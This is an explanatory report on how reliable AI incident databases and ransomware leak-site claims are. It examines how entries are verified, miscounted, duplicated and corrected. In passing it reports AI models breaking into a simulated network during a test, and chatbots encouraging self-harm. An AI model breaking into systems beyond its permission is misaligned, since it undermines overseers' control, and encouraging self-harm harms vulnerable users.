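# How reliable are public reports of AI incidents and misuse?

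## What does a report of an AI incident claim, and how can it be wrong?

An AI incident is an event in which, by someone's account, an AI system played a part in harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. Examples include a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian and a fraud that relies on a cloned voice. The public learns of incidents mostly from news stories, lawsuits, company statements and the publications of security firms. Two large public databases collect these accounts. The Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database (AIID), and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of 38 countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that attempts to track harm from AI rely heavily on raw counts from such databases. It therefore matters what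 an entry claims and whether anyone has checked it.

### Incidents, hazards, reports and records

The two organisations define an incident in different words. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives the AIID's definition as an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system "is implicated". An implicated system played an important role in the chain of events, though it need not be the main cause. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) explains that whether something counts as an incident usually depends on whether someone alleges that it meets the criteria.

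The OECD's definition, which Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, set out, drops that word. An incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the "development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems" leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or harm to people's health, including mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
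- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment, with financial loss counted as harm to property

Both databases hold allegations, although this reads as if the harm were a settled fact. The monitor draws on news articles, and *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* warns that the OECD does not independently verify them.

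An AI hazard is a circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident but has not yet done so. The AIID's nearest term is "issue". McGregor and colleagues give the example of research in which small alterations to street signs fooled image-recognition software, a weakness that nobody had yet exploited. Definitions differ on near misses, such as when a bank clerk stops a customer who is about to send money to a scammer with a cloned voice. Atherton and McGregor treat that as near harm, and so as an incident, while Perset and Aranda class near misses as hazards. The same event would therefore add to one database's incident count but not the other's.

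Misuse is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm or help cause it. Both definitions cover misuse, so an incident can involve a system that works exactly as its makers intended.

A report is a single source document, such as an article, a court filing or a company statement. A record is the database's entry for one event, and it may be based on many reports. If someone files a lawsuit a year after a crash, an editor should add the court filing to the existing record as another report. If the editor opens a new record instead, the database counts the crash twice.

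### Six claims in one report

For example, a headline might report that a firm lost $25 million to a deepfake video call. (A deepfake is synthetic video or audio that imitates a real person.) The headline claims that the event happened, that harm followed, that the criminals used AI (AI involvement), and that the harm would not have happened in much the same way without it (AI contribution). The full story usually adds who was responsible and how large the harm was. Each of these six claims has its own evidence, and any one of them can be false while the rest are true.

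The case behind that headline is unusually well documented. In mid-January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong finance department of Arup, a London-based engineering firm, received a message, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain, about a secret transaction. The employee joined a video conference with what looked like the chief financial officer and other company representatives, then made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million to five bank accounts over a week, according to the South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*. Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reported that police said everyone on the call except the victim was an impersonation.

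The evidence for both the event and the harm is very strong. Police received a report on 29 January. Arup has acknowledged the fraud, and its *Financial Statements and Reports* for the year to March 2025 list it among the previous year's exceptional costs. A company has little reason to invent a loss in audited accounts.

AI involvement also has good support. ITV News' *British engineering giant Arup victim of £20m deepfake scam* (2024) quoted a company spokesperson confirming that "fake voices and images were used". The fullest official account is the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a June 2024 written reply to a legislator, which doesn't name the firm but matches the details of the case. Police believed that the fraudsters had made the video conference in advance, using clips and voice recordings of the executive that they found online. Neither statement names the software or describes a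 technical examination of the footage. The claim therefore rests on the word of the victim and the police, which is stronger evidence than most AI incidents have, but weaker than forensic proof.

It is harder to say whether AI contributed. Because the fraudsters had recorded the meeting beforehand, they never interacted with the employee during it. They gave an instruction, ended the call on a pretext and sent further payment instructions by instant message. The chair's foreword in Arup's *Financial Statement 2024* mentions fake signatures alongside the fake voice and images, and signatures can be forged without AI. Rob Greig, Arup's chief information officer, called the affair "technology-enhanced social engineering" in the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025), and added that people have committed this kind of crime since the beginning of written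 history. However, Fortune (2024) reported that the employee was suspicious at first but put the suspicions aside before paying, most likely because the people on the call looked like familiar colleagues. AI probably did make the difference, but that is an inference from the order of events, and fraudsters have persuaded finance staff to make large transfers by email alone.

There is almost no public evidence about who was responsible for the Arup fraud. Police had made no arrests by early February 2024 and were still investigating in June. Arup's accounts attribute the fraud to "an external third party". Writers who name a gang or blame a particular deepfake program are adding details that this evidence doesn't support.

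The loss of HK$200 million was about US$25.6 million, or roughly £20 million. Arup (2024) gave a total of £25.4 million for the fraud and its associated costs. That total is about a quarter larger, presumably because it includes the cost of the investigation and clean-up. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, and a reader who overlooks the currencies could mistake US$25.6 million and £25.4 million for nearly the same amount.

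Writers add errors as they retell the story. Trustword, a website, describes the call as a "real-time" deepfake of several people, which would have been much harder technically than playing a prepared video. Gupta's *The $25 Million Deepfake* dates the call to September 2025, about twenty months late, and an editor who trusted that date could open a second record for the same fraud. An editor could just as easily treat two frauds as one. In May 2024 Hong Kong police took on another case in which a fake British chief financial officer used a video conference to tell an employee, this one at a trading company, to transfer nearly HK$4 million. An editor in a hurry could add that case to the Arup record, leaving a real incident without a record of its own.

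### Six filters between an event and a database

Arup's loss reached the databases because each of the many steps needed to record it went right. Most incidents are smaller and have more chances to go unrecorded. The table shows how many of 10,000 imaginary incidents would remain after each of six filters. All its numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Filter | What has to happen | Share that passes | Incidents left |
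|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices the harm | 60% | 6,000 |
| Attribution to AI | Someone recognises that AI played a part | 50% | 3,000 |
| Recording | An organisation logs the case as one that involves AI | 50% | 1,500 |
| Disclosure | Someone makes the case public | 20% | 300 |
| Capture | The database's editors or software find the published account | 50% | 150 |
| Scope | The event fits the database's definition | 80% | 120 |

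Only 1.2% of the incidents end up in the database, even though five of the six filters let through at least half of what reaches them. Because the rates multiply, raising disclosure from 20% to 40% would double the number of records from 120 to 240, even if the amount of harm stayed the same.

Hong Kong's police statistics are an example of the recording filter. A legislator asked how many blackmail cases since 2025 had involved deepfakes and other AI-generated material. The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ11* of July 2026 reports that police had received 2,143 blackmail cases by the end of May 2026 but could not say how many involved AI, because they treat AI as a tool and not as a category of crime. The police have kept separate figures for deepfake fraud since 2023, and had recorded three cases by the end of May 2024. The legislator who prompted that disclosure had cited a study that found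 a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in Hong Kong within a year. The two findings can both be true, because a tenfold rise can start from a very small number and researchers may count attempts that victims never reported to the police.

Disclosure can be slow and partial, even in a famous case. Hong Kong police described the Arup fraud in February 2024 without naming the company, which identified itself only in May. Capture depends on a database's sources. Mengesha and colleagues note that databases built from news stories favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English over harm that is slow or diffuse. Some exclusions from a database's scope are deliberate and sensible. Atherton and McGregor would leave out a company AI programme that exposed staff data through ordinary access-control faults, since no AI component caused the leak.

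The filters also make the recorded incidents unrepresentative, because the same kinds of cases tend to pass all of them. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 incidents are severe and have a 90% chance of passing each filter, while the other 9,900 are minor and have a 40% chance. About 53 severe incidents and 41 minor ones reach the database, so severe cases make up more than half of its entries even though they were only 1% of all incidents.

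### False entries and missing ones

Precision is the share of recorded incidents that happened as described. Coverage is the share of real incidents that a database records. If the database in the earlier example holds 80 bad records (invented events, duplicates, and ordinary crimes blamed on AI) alongside its 120 genuine ones, its precision is 120 out of 200, or 60%, and its coverage is still 1.2%. Both errors can be large at once, and they do not cancel out, because a false record does not replace a missing one.

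Fixing one kind of error can worsen the other. If the editors required official confirmation for every entry, they might remove all 80 bad records along with 70 of the good ones. Precision would rise to 100%, but coverage would fall to 0.5%.

Precision also depends on which of the six claims one tests. Trustword's version of the Arup case is right about the event and the loss but wrong about how the deception worked. Similarly, a database can be reliable on whether something happened and much weaker on what AI had to do with it. If each of the six claims in a record had a 90% chance of being right, and errors were independent, only 53% of records would be entirely right. Real errors cluster, so the true figure would differ.

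Mengesha and colleagues searched for cases in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm among American users, or failed to discourage it. The OECD's monitor returned 77 matches for 2025. Many were duplicates, and others were composite narratives, meaning articles about a pattern or trend that a database counts as a single event. After the researchers removed both, three individual cases remained. Extrapolating from figures published by OpenAI, they roughly estimated that there were about 4 million such conversations that year. The comparison is loose because most of those conversations presumably led to no reportable injury, but the 77 matches are still hard to treat as a measure of anything. The same search of the AIID produced 12 matches, only six of them individual cases. The estimated harm count for the 12 was between 10,014 and 110,025, nearly all of it from two composite narratives.

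### Who reports, and what they stand to gain

No one who reports an incident sees all of it, and most have some interest in how the story comes out.

| Who reports | What they can see | Why they might overstate | Why they might stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | Their own losses and the messages or calls they received; rarely the attacker's tools | A brilliant AI attack excuses weak controls; a bigger loss supports a bigger claim | Embarrassment, lawsuits, nervous customers |
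| Attackers | Their own methods and what they took | Frightened victims pay; other criminals are impressed | Fear of arrest; a method works longer if nobody knows it |
| Security vendors | Customers' networks and samples of malicious software | A new threat sells products and attracts press | Client confidentiality |
| AI companies | Prompts, outputs and accounts on their own services; little of what happens afterwards | Credit for vigilance; an impression of powerful models | Liability, regulation, bad publicity |
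| Journalists | Documents, and whatever their sources will tell them | A striking story finds more readers | Legal risk; small cases make dull copy |
| Courts | Evidence that the parties produce, some of it under oath | Judges gain little, but each side's lawyers plead their strongest version | Settlements and sealed files |
| Regulators and police | Complaints, and documents they can compel people to hand over | A growing threat justifies budgets and powers | Open investigations; their own failures |

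A motive to distort a report is only a reason to check it. Arup's accounts refer to a "social engineering led attack" and don't mention AI, although by the table's logic the firm should have emphasized it, since falling for a sophisticated deception looks less careless. Greig even remarked that the word "deepfake" makes simple impersonation sound glamorous. Arup was more insistent that nobody had compromised its systems, which is what a client would most want to hear. That may well be true, since the firm said it had hired outside experts to investigate, but Arup also had the most to lose if it were false.

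The number of reports is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. Hong Kong Free Press relied on police statements, some of them made to the news agency AFP. ITV News used a statement that Arup had given to CNN, Fortune retold CNN's story, and the South China Morning Post combined the police account with Arup's. These four outlets drew on two original sources, Arup and the police, and the police inquiry began with what the victim told them.

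## How do the main databases check what they record?

None of the main AI incident databases sends anyone to investigate what happened. Their editors or software work from what other people have published, so they check the source more than the event. In the second version of the AIID's editorial guide, dated 1 October 2026, Atherton and McGregor state as their governing principle that the database records publicly documented allegations and "does not independently adjudicate every factual claim".

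### How a submission becomes an AIID record

Anyone can send a report to the AIID through a web form, and an editor reviews it before it appears. Record 1558, for example, concerns an emergency motion that the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed in a bankruptcy case on 9 April 2026, and that contained AI-generated legal errors. An editor who receives an article about the motion first searches for an existing record. If there is none, the editor works through five questions:

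1. Is there a specific event? The filing has a date and a court, so it passes. A general trend would not.
2. Can the editor identify an AI system? The source has to establish that AI played a part, although the exact model can remain unknown. Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to guess the developer from a law firm's clients.
3. Did the AI help to cause the harm? This is the question of AI contribution, which was among the hardest to settle in the Arup case. The editor usually has to answer it from press coverage or court papers.
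4. Was there harm, or credible near harm? Errors that a lawyer catches in a private draft don't count. Once the firm files them, they burden the court and the other parties.
5. Is the evidence adequate? At least one source has to support the essential event.

For the first source in a record, editors prefer a primary public document, such as a court filing, a regulator's notice or a company's own disclosure. Their next choices are independent reports with clear sourcing, then specialist or local outlets with facts that nobody else has. A first-hand social media post comes last, for cases where it is the only direct evidence. The ranking doesn't set a minimum standard, so a record can rest on a single local article that repeats what a victim told the reporter. Atherton and McGregor do ask editors to consider how independent a source is and how close it was to the event. They also warn that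 the output of deepfake-detection software may not be enough to state as fact that AI made a video.

Before publishing, the editor runs a "60-second check", which includes comparing the report's title, author, date and text with the original. A record could pass this check even if the incident never happened, as long as a respectable source had described it.

### What "reportedly" tells a reader

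The AIID shows doubt mainly through its wording. Editors should write "allegedly" or "reportedly" when a claim comes from a source's allegation or a pending lawsuit. They can state an event directly if a company has admitted it or a court or regulator has made a formal finding. A claim settled without an admission remains an allegation.

In practice, the AIID hedges almost every title. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the 148 records added between May and July 2026, and all but six of their titles contain "reportedly", "allegedly", "purportedly" or a close variant. Hedges this common can't help readers separate strong evidence from weak. The AIID uses "reportedly" for a Zoox robotaxi entering a smoke-filled fire scene, although the same title mentions the recall that followed. It also uses the word for scammers defrauding a mother in California with a clone of her daughter's voice,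 a case in which the victim may be the only person who heard the voice.

It is more useful to notice which claim a title hedges. One title describes a "purportedly AI-generated image" that prompted an emergency investigation of a nonexistent fire at a South African school. It presents the investigation as fact and hedges only the AI involvement. A reader who knows to look for this distinction can learn from it, but counting titles misses it.

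### Who finds the incidents

A small group submits most of the reports in the AIID. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions by spring 2026, of which 123 named contributors had sent 4,932, or 84%. In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) found that seven names in the submitter field accounted for just over 70% of the 657 incidents in the AIID in May 2024. One of the seven was "Anonymous", which may cover many people, but Daniel Atherton, who co-wrote the guide, had submitted 23% himself. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found that most submitters send a single report and that the top submitters are, or have been, AIID editors, so the people who look for incidents overlap heavily with the people who decide what counts as one.

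Fifteen of the 148 new records in Atherton's list concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton explains that reports of fake election videos there prompted a search through older local coverage for earlier cases, which had received little or no attention abroad. The search captured incidents that the AIID would otherwise have missed, but Atherton warns that the resulting cluster doesn't measure how often such incidents happen in Kosovo.

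### The OECD's automated monitor

The OECD's monitor relies on software for nearly all of this work. It starts with Event Registry, a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into clusters. The OECD describes five steps:

1. Software retrieves the clusters that carry tags such as "machine learning" or "facial recognition", about 1,000 a day.
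2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, filters out clusters that seem unrelated to harm. A larger one, GPT-4o, labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated events.
3. The same models label each article separately, and the cluster takes the most common label among its articles.
4. A third model, o3-mini, writes a title, a summary and details such as the country and type of harm. It works from three articles, which the software picks by how highly their outlets rank in their own countries.
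5. The software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini determines whether the new event belongs with any of them.

In the published method, no person reads the entry. All three models date from 2024 or early 2025, so they are well behind the best available in December 2026.

The vote in step 3 only decides whether the articles describe harm that has happened or harm that might happen. Several articles have to agree, but their agreement does not necessarily corroborate what they report. If ten newspapers reprint one mistaken agency story, all ten count toward the same result.

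The software runs every day on events from one to four days earlier. The OECD chose this window to capture the peak of media coverage, and acknowledges that the software is likely to misclassify later articles as separate events. The similarity check in step 5 should catch some of these errors.

Automation makes the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* much larger than the AIID. In spring 2026 the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, according to Mengesha and colleagues, while the AIID held 1,460 incidents. By 2 December 2026 the monitor listed about 19,533 entries, an increase of roughly 5,000 in half a year or a little more. The AIID added 148 incidents in three months.

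The software made errors in some of the newest entries on that date. One entry combined a story about OpenAI's models breaking into a simulated company network during a test in Britain with a separate story about attackers using AI tools to breach government systems in Canada. The software labelled the pair an incident and gave as a reason that the British test "demonstrates realized harm from AI use", although the network was a simulation. Another entry with the same date covered the Canadian breach again.

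Eight of the 20 newest entries were hazards, and all eight were warnings, forecasts, announcements or rumours. One was a prediction by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that advanced AI could cause asset prices to collapse. Another was a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre into orbit. A third was a rumour that an AI laboratory had cracked RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption, although experts and agencies had found no evidence of a breach. The OECD's definition of a hazard is broad enough to include most of these. The monitor's total includes such entries, so it is not a count of things that went wrong.

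### MIT's tracker and AIAAIC

The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses a language model to classify incidents from the AIID and doesn't collect its own. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes two requests to a version of Anthropic's Claude for each incident. The first produces a summary, a list of the reported harms and a classification by type and cause of risk. The second rates the severity of each harm using only the list, because Mylius found that commentary in the original articles led to misclassifications. In spot-checks, about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's, and some were much further off.

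MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) now reports that the classifier agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. However, the pilot study compared ratings on only ten incidents. Even if the classifier had matched the experts on all ten, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 26% at the 95% confidence level.

Even a perfect classifier couldn't establish whether an incident happened, and it would give an invented event a severity score just as it would a real one. Hedges such as "allegedly" also tend to be lost during classification. MIT's *How is AI harming us?* describes its 1,600 incidents as "real-world", and a chart of severity scores doesn't show which incidents are only alleged. MIT does warn users that the underlying reports vary in quality, and advises them to treat trends as indicative.

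The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) works more like the AIID. Agarwal and Nene submitted an incident to both and found that each accepts submissions from anyone and has someone review them before publication. In May 2024, AIAAIC had 905 entries in a public spreadsheet that doesn't show who contributed them.

Agarwal and Nene also checked six AIAAIC entries from 2024 with global scope for misclassification, and judged that three might not be incidents, depending on the definition. Two were about companies using other people's images or videos to train AI, and one was about scientific journals that published papers with AI-generated introductions. This is weak evidence of error, because six entries are too few to estimate an error rate. AIAAIC also sets out to record controversies as well as incidents, so all three may be correct by its own rules.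 The finding matters more for anyone who combines the databases, since an entry that fits one database's definition may not fit another's.

### From 77 matches to three cases

Mengesha and colleagues' search for cases linking chatbots to self-harm is the best test of these procedures. They used a language model to find matching records in the AIID. The OECD's monitor doesn't allow bulk downloads, so they combined batches of up to 100 results, filtered for American events in which chatbots or content generators had led to death, injury or psychological harm. They then inspected the matches by hand.

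| Database | Matches, 2024 | Individual cases, 2024 | Matches, 2025 | Individual cases, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | 2 | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| OECD monitor | 8 | 1 | 77 | 3 |

Of the other six AIID matches for 2025, three were safety tests in which researchers prompted chatbots to give harmful answers, and three were composite narratives. The composites came from a warning by the American Psychological Association about chatbots on Character.AI, an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and a survey of chatbot personas that seemed to promote harm. All six describe something real, but none identifies a person whom a chatbot harmed on a particular day.

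Most of the OECD's matches were reports of actual self-harm, the lawsuits that followed, or composites. The four-day window probably explains many of the duplicates, because one death can reach the news when it happens, when the family sues and when the company settles, and months may separate these stories. Duplicates and composites can both be accurate, so the 77 matches don't mean that 74 stories were false. But duplicates inflate a count of events, and composites don't belong in one.

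The errors also distort trends. A chart of the OECD's raw matches would show a nearly tenfold rise from 2024 to 2025, while the number of individual cases rose from one to three. Neither figure shows whether chatbots became more dangerous, because neither accounts for how many people were using them.

This result covers a single topic, and one that attracts a great deal of commentary. Robotaxi crashes, which have a time and a place, would probably produce fewer composites. The searches also used different filters, so the AIID's six cases and the OECD's three aren't strictly comparable. Finally, the comparison favours the AIID, and so far it comes partly from one of the AIID's own editors, Sean McGregor, who co-wrote both the database's guide and the paper. The counts are specific enough for someone else to repeat.

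The October 2026 guide would probably exclude the six AIID matches that weren't individual cases. Atherton and McGregor now presume against including failures that occur only in testing, and they classify studies that report a pattern without identifiable events as issues. Older records may remain for some time, because the guide leaves cleaning them up to a separate project.

### What editors can't find out

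Better procedures would remove most duplicates, but they wouldn't settle what happened in each case. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, reviewed more than 750 AIID incidents and concluded that some uncertainty is unavoidable. Some facts are known to somebody but not to the public, such as which version of a model a company was running or how many customers it affected. Other facts are unavailable to anyone, for example because a company didn't log what its system did or someone destroyed the logs. Nobody can observe whether the harm would have happened without the AI. Paeth and colleagues therefore expect gaps even where the law requires companies to report.

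The number of incidents in a database can depend on how editors divide events into records. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It isn't clear when the algorithm came into use, or when the harm ended, since some children went into foster care. The AIID has one record for the whole affair. An editor could reasonably have created one for each family, which would have added thousands of incidents to the database without adding any new facts.

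Databases can record their uncertainty about an incident. Paeth and colleagues describe a classification scheme in which annotators mark each technical cause as "known" or "potential" and copy the passage that supports it. At the time of writing, the scheme covered only 188 incidents. The 2026 guide also gives editors a standard note for doubtful cases that attributes the claim of AI involvement to a named source, but the note is optional.

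### Corrections and withdrawals

When later reporting casts doubt on the evidence for a record, AIID editors are supposed to pause work on it or revise it. Atherton and McGregor give two examples, a forged forensic report and a disputed finding that a video was a deepfake. If the evidence no longer supports AI involvement, editors may reclassify the record or remove it. They should correct errors openly and leave a note if they change which event a record covers. When they merge two records of the same event, the retired record's number leads to the record they keep.

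The guide includes no instruction to post a public notice when a record is removed. Agarwal and Nene note that the AIID publishes a snapshot of the database every week, so a researcher could find removed records by comparing old snapshots with newer ones. That would be laborious and wouldn't necessarily show why a record was removed.

Titles can change too. In August 2026, the title of record 1558, on Sullivan & Cromwell's faulty motion, included the words "Reportedly Filed". In the October guide, Atherton and McGregor's example of a good title describes the same filing without "reportedly". Such a revision can be proper, because the rules allow a direct statement once a company has admitted an event. But someone who copied the August title would have a less certain account of the event than someone who used the October one.

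The OECD's published method has no procedure for corrections. The software writes each summary once, when the entry first appears. If a newspaper later retracted its story, the software would probably open a separate entry for the retraction or discard it as unrelated, and the original summary would stay unchanged. The OECD is relabelling its entries from before November 2024 with the current method, but this doesn't test whether the original articles were right.

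Outsiders may also struggle to challenge a label. Each entry has a field that should explain why the monitor counts the event as an incident or a hazard. In the OECD's entry about a website that made counterfeit identity documents, *AI-Generated Fake IDs Bypass Crypto Exchange KYC Checks, OKX Says Industry-Wide Issue*, that field only repeats the article's opening sentence.

Errors in the AIID carry over to MIT's tracker. The tool stores a short justification for each classification, so a reviewer can trace a bad severity score. But errors in the underlying facts have to be corrected in the AIID, and the corrections presumably reach the tracker only when MIT processes the record again.

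### The case for recording allegations

The AIID records incidents with little verification rather than waiting for proof. Paeth and colleagues argue that uncertainty hasn't stopped incident reporting in aviation or cybersecurity, and that the purpose is to make similar failures less likely. Waiting could delay fixes, because a lawsuit over a chatbot can take years and an engineer could act on a plausible account of the failure much sooner. Many incidents will never come before a court or a regulator. A rule requiring official confirmation would probably exclude most of the Kosovo records.

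Allegations are also useful for studying how people respond. Richards and colleagues accept that media reports rarely contain enough technical detail to prevent the next failure. They use the AIID to study which incidents lead companies to apologise or legislators to act, which depends less on every detail being right.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that people report so few AI harms that even a database that counts some incidents several times probably undercounts the total. This is persuasive for the total number of most kinds of harm, but it is a much weaker defence of any single record, because unreported cases elsewhere don't help a company that has been falsely accused.

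## How often are extortion groups' claims of breaches true?

Finding out how often unverified accusations are true requires comparing them with evidence that doesn't come from the accuser. This is rarely possible for AI incidents but easier for ransomware, malicious software that encrypts an organisation's files so that criminals can demand money for the key. Ransomware groups publicly name many of their victims, and some of those victims separately notify customers, report the crime to the police or hire investigators. Researchers can therefore check the groups' claims against the victims' reports.

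### How a leak site works

Extortion groups use leak sites to name organisations they say they have breached and to threaten to publish the stolen data. Each organisation's entry is called a listing. GuidePoint Security's *GRITREP* (2026) explains that a listing on a typical site gives some details of the theft and a countdown to publication. The site also has the group's contact details and an invitation for other criminals to join.

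Extortion groups list a victim on their leak site late in an attack. The attackers first get into the network, for example with a phishing email, then copy sensitive files, encrypt the originals and open negotiations. The group normally lists the victim only if it doesn't pay, then publishes or auctions the data when a countdown ends. Leak sites therefore leave out many organisations that paid, and they may also leave out failed attacks. Comparitech's *Ransomware roundup* (2026), a regular count by a research firm, describes CHS Villach, an Austrian school that said it had stopped an attack before it led to a data breach. The group reportedly responsible had not listed the school by early March.

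Leak sites are often part of ransomware-as-a-service, in which a core group supplies the software, the negotiation pages and the leak site, while affiliates carry out the attacks and share the ransom with the core group. One such group, KryBit, let its affiliates keep 80%. A leak site therefore helps to recruit affiliates as well as to threaten victims.

A listing contains several claims: that somebody breached the organisation, that this group did it, that the breach is recent, and that the group holds a certain amount of data. Some of these can be true while others are false. In January 2026, a group called Everest said it had taken 1.4 terabytes of data from the American company Iron Mountain. Iron Mountain acknowledged a breach, but said that it mostly involved marketing materials and that nobody had launched ransomware on its systems. Comparitech nevertheless counts this as a confirmed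 ransomware attack.

Extortion groups' claims about how much data they stole are especially unreliable as statistics. For all the attacks that Comparitech recorded in 2025, the claims add up to 32.7 petabytes. One claim by the group Qilin, about an American manufacturer, accounts for 31.09 petabytes (95%) of that total, and the manufacturer hasn't confirmed it.

It is sometimes unclear whether a listing should count as true. MIP Holdings, a South African technology company, paid a group called The Gentlemen to delete data stolen in June 2026. *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports that the group later began listing MIP's clients to get a ransom from them too. The group may well hold those clients' data, but it got the data by breaching MIP. A tracker that counts each listing as an attack would count that one breach many times.

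### Why groups lie, and why some have a reputation to protect

One reason extortion groups invent victims is to recruit affiliates. A long list of victims makes a new group look successful, and some groups charge affiliates to join. In early 2024, a group called Mogilevich used invented victims to collect money from other criminals, then admitted that its members were "professional fraudsters". It said it had taken at least $85,000, but that claim may also be false.

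Another motive is to pressure organisations that can't tell whether they've had a breach. GuidePoint Security cites research by Jon DiMaggio on the group RansomedVC, whose operator admitted inventing some attacks and created fake data to deceive one victim in September 2023. In other cases the operator bought or stole data that other criminals had taken.

False claims also attract attention that a group can use to promote other ventures. FunkSec appeared in late 2024 with simple encryption software it had developed with AI tools, and later opened a data auction site and a forum. GuidePoint Security judges that neither was particularly successful.

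An established group has more to lose by lying. A victim will pay only if it believes that the group has its data, and it can often test this by asking for a sample or examining its own systems. A group that often bluffed would presumably find it harder to collect ransoms. The published evidence for this argument is thin, but some of it supports the argument. *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Junger and colleagues, 2025) suggests that groups choose high-profile victims to build their reputations and may leave out small firms to protect those reputations. The security firm Intel 471 (2026) contrasts two groups that claimed similar numbers of victims. Clop, which has a proven record, claimed as many as 130 in 2023 after exploiting weaknesses in file-transfer servers, while a newcomer could prove none of its claims.

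Reputation protects least against false claims when a group is new or in trouble. LockBit was one of the best-known ransomware groups when police disrupted it in Operation Cronos. It then posted data from Evolve Bank and claimed it came from the US Federal Reserve. Bitdefender's *Claimed Twice* (2026), an analysis by another security firm, finds the false attribution hard to explain as a mistake. The breach was real, though, and Evolve later notified more than 7.6 million people.

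A group that tells the truth about having data may still break its promises. MIP's clients appeared on the site even after MIP paid.

### What Comparitech's confirmed shares measure

Comparitech counts an attack as confirmed if the targeted organisation publicly discloses that it involved ransomware, or acknowledges a cyber attack that coincides with a group's claim. It counts all other claims as unconfirmed. The table shows the results for several periods.

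| Period | When counted | Attacks | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | End-of-year report | 5,461 | 1,204 | 22% |
| 2024 | A year later | 5,631 | 1,533 | 27% |
| 2025 | End-of-year report | 7,419 | 1,173 | 16% |
| January–March 2026 | First quarterly report | 2,200 | 193 | 9% |
| July–September 2026 | First quarterly report | 2,627 | 247 | 9% |

The 84% of claims in 2025 that were unconfirmed may include both lies and real breaches that the victims did not disclose. Many victims have good reasons to keep quiet, and not every country requires them to disclose a breach.

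Differences between sectors suggest that many claims go unconfirmed because victims stay silent. In 2025, government bodies confirmed 196 of 374 attacks (52%), while educational institutions confirmed 37%, healthcare providers 30% and businesses 12%. The simpler explanation for this gap is that a private company can hide an outage more easily than a town hall can, though criminals might also lie more often about businesses.

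Confirmation also takes time. Comparitech's count of confirmed attacks for February 2026 rose from 38 in its first report on the month to 54 about a month later. Its count for 2024 rose by 329 in the year after its first annual report. In a separate study of more than 2,600 attacks in the United States since 2018, Comparitech found that organisations took an average of 4.1 months to report a data breach after a ransomware attack. The slowest, Ventura Orthopedics, was attacked in July 2020 and started notifying patients in September 2023. It had initially believed that the breach affected only one patient.

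The count of confirmed attacks for January 2026 seems to have risen in the same way. Comparitech first counted 50 confirmed attacks out of 711. It later reported 193 confirmed attacks for the first quarter. Its March edition had 54 for February and 55 for March, which leaves 84 for January. The revised January count may be somewhat lower than 84, because the February and March counts could have grown before the quarterly report came out. The same subtraction gives a new January total of about 728 attacks, confirmed or not, so the confirmed share rose from 7% to as much as 12%.

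The lag only partly explains why recent periods look worse than older ones. The share of claims confirmed in Comparitech's first annual count fell from 22% for 2024 to 16% for 2025, even though it made both counts at the end of the year in question. The totals don't show whether groups lied more often or listed more organisations that could keep a breach quiet.

Finally, the totals include attacks that no group has claimed. Of the 50 confirmed attacks in the first January count, at least 11 were known only from the victims, including those on a Belgian hospital and three US local governments. These belong in a count of ransomware attacks, but they are irrelevant to whether the groups' claims are true, and including them makes the groups look more honest than the evidence shows.

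A few confirmations may also refer to a different attack from the one the group claimed. LockBit claimed an attack on OMAX Autos, an Indian manufacturer, in February 2026, and Comparitech noted an attack on the company in March. It wasn't clear whether they were the same attack.

### Dutch listings and police records

A better test uses records that victims create in private. Meurs and colleagues compiled three lists of ransomware attacks on Dutch companies from 2019 to 2022. The police supplied 434 reports, and the country's leading incident-response firm, which helps victims recover, supplied 69 cases. The third list contained leak-site listings from the tracker ecrime.ch. The researchers linked the lists by victim name, victim size and date.

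The researchers wanted to estimate how many attacks all three lists had missed, but their counts also show how many listings match a record held by the police or the firm.

| Company size | Listings | Listings with a match | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large (more than 250 employees) | 19 | 11 | 58% |
| Medium (51–250) | 21 | 14 | 67% |
| Small (1–50) | 23 | 8 | 35% |
| All | 63 | 33 | 52% |

Elsewhere in the paper, Meurs and colleagues give the number of listings as 61, not 63, without explaining the difference. The discrepancy hardly matters here, because removing any two listings would leave the overall share between 51% and 54%.

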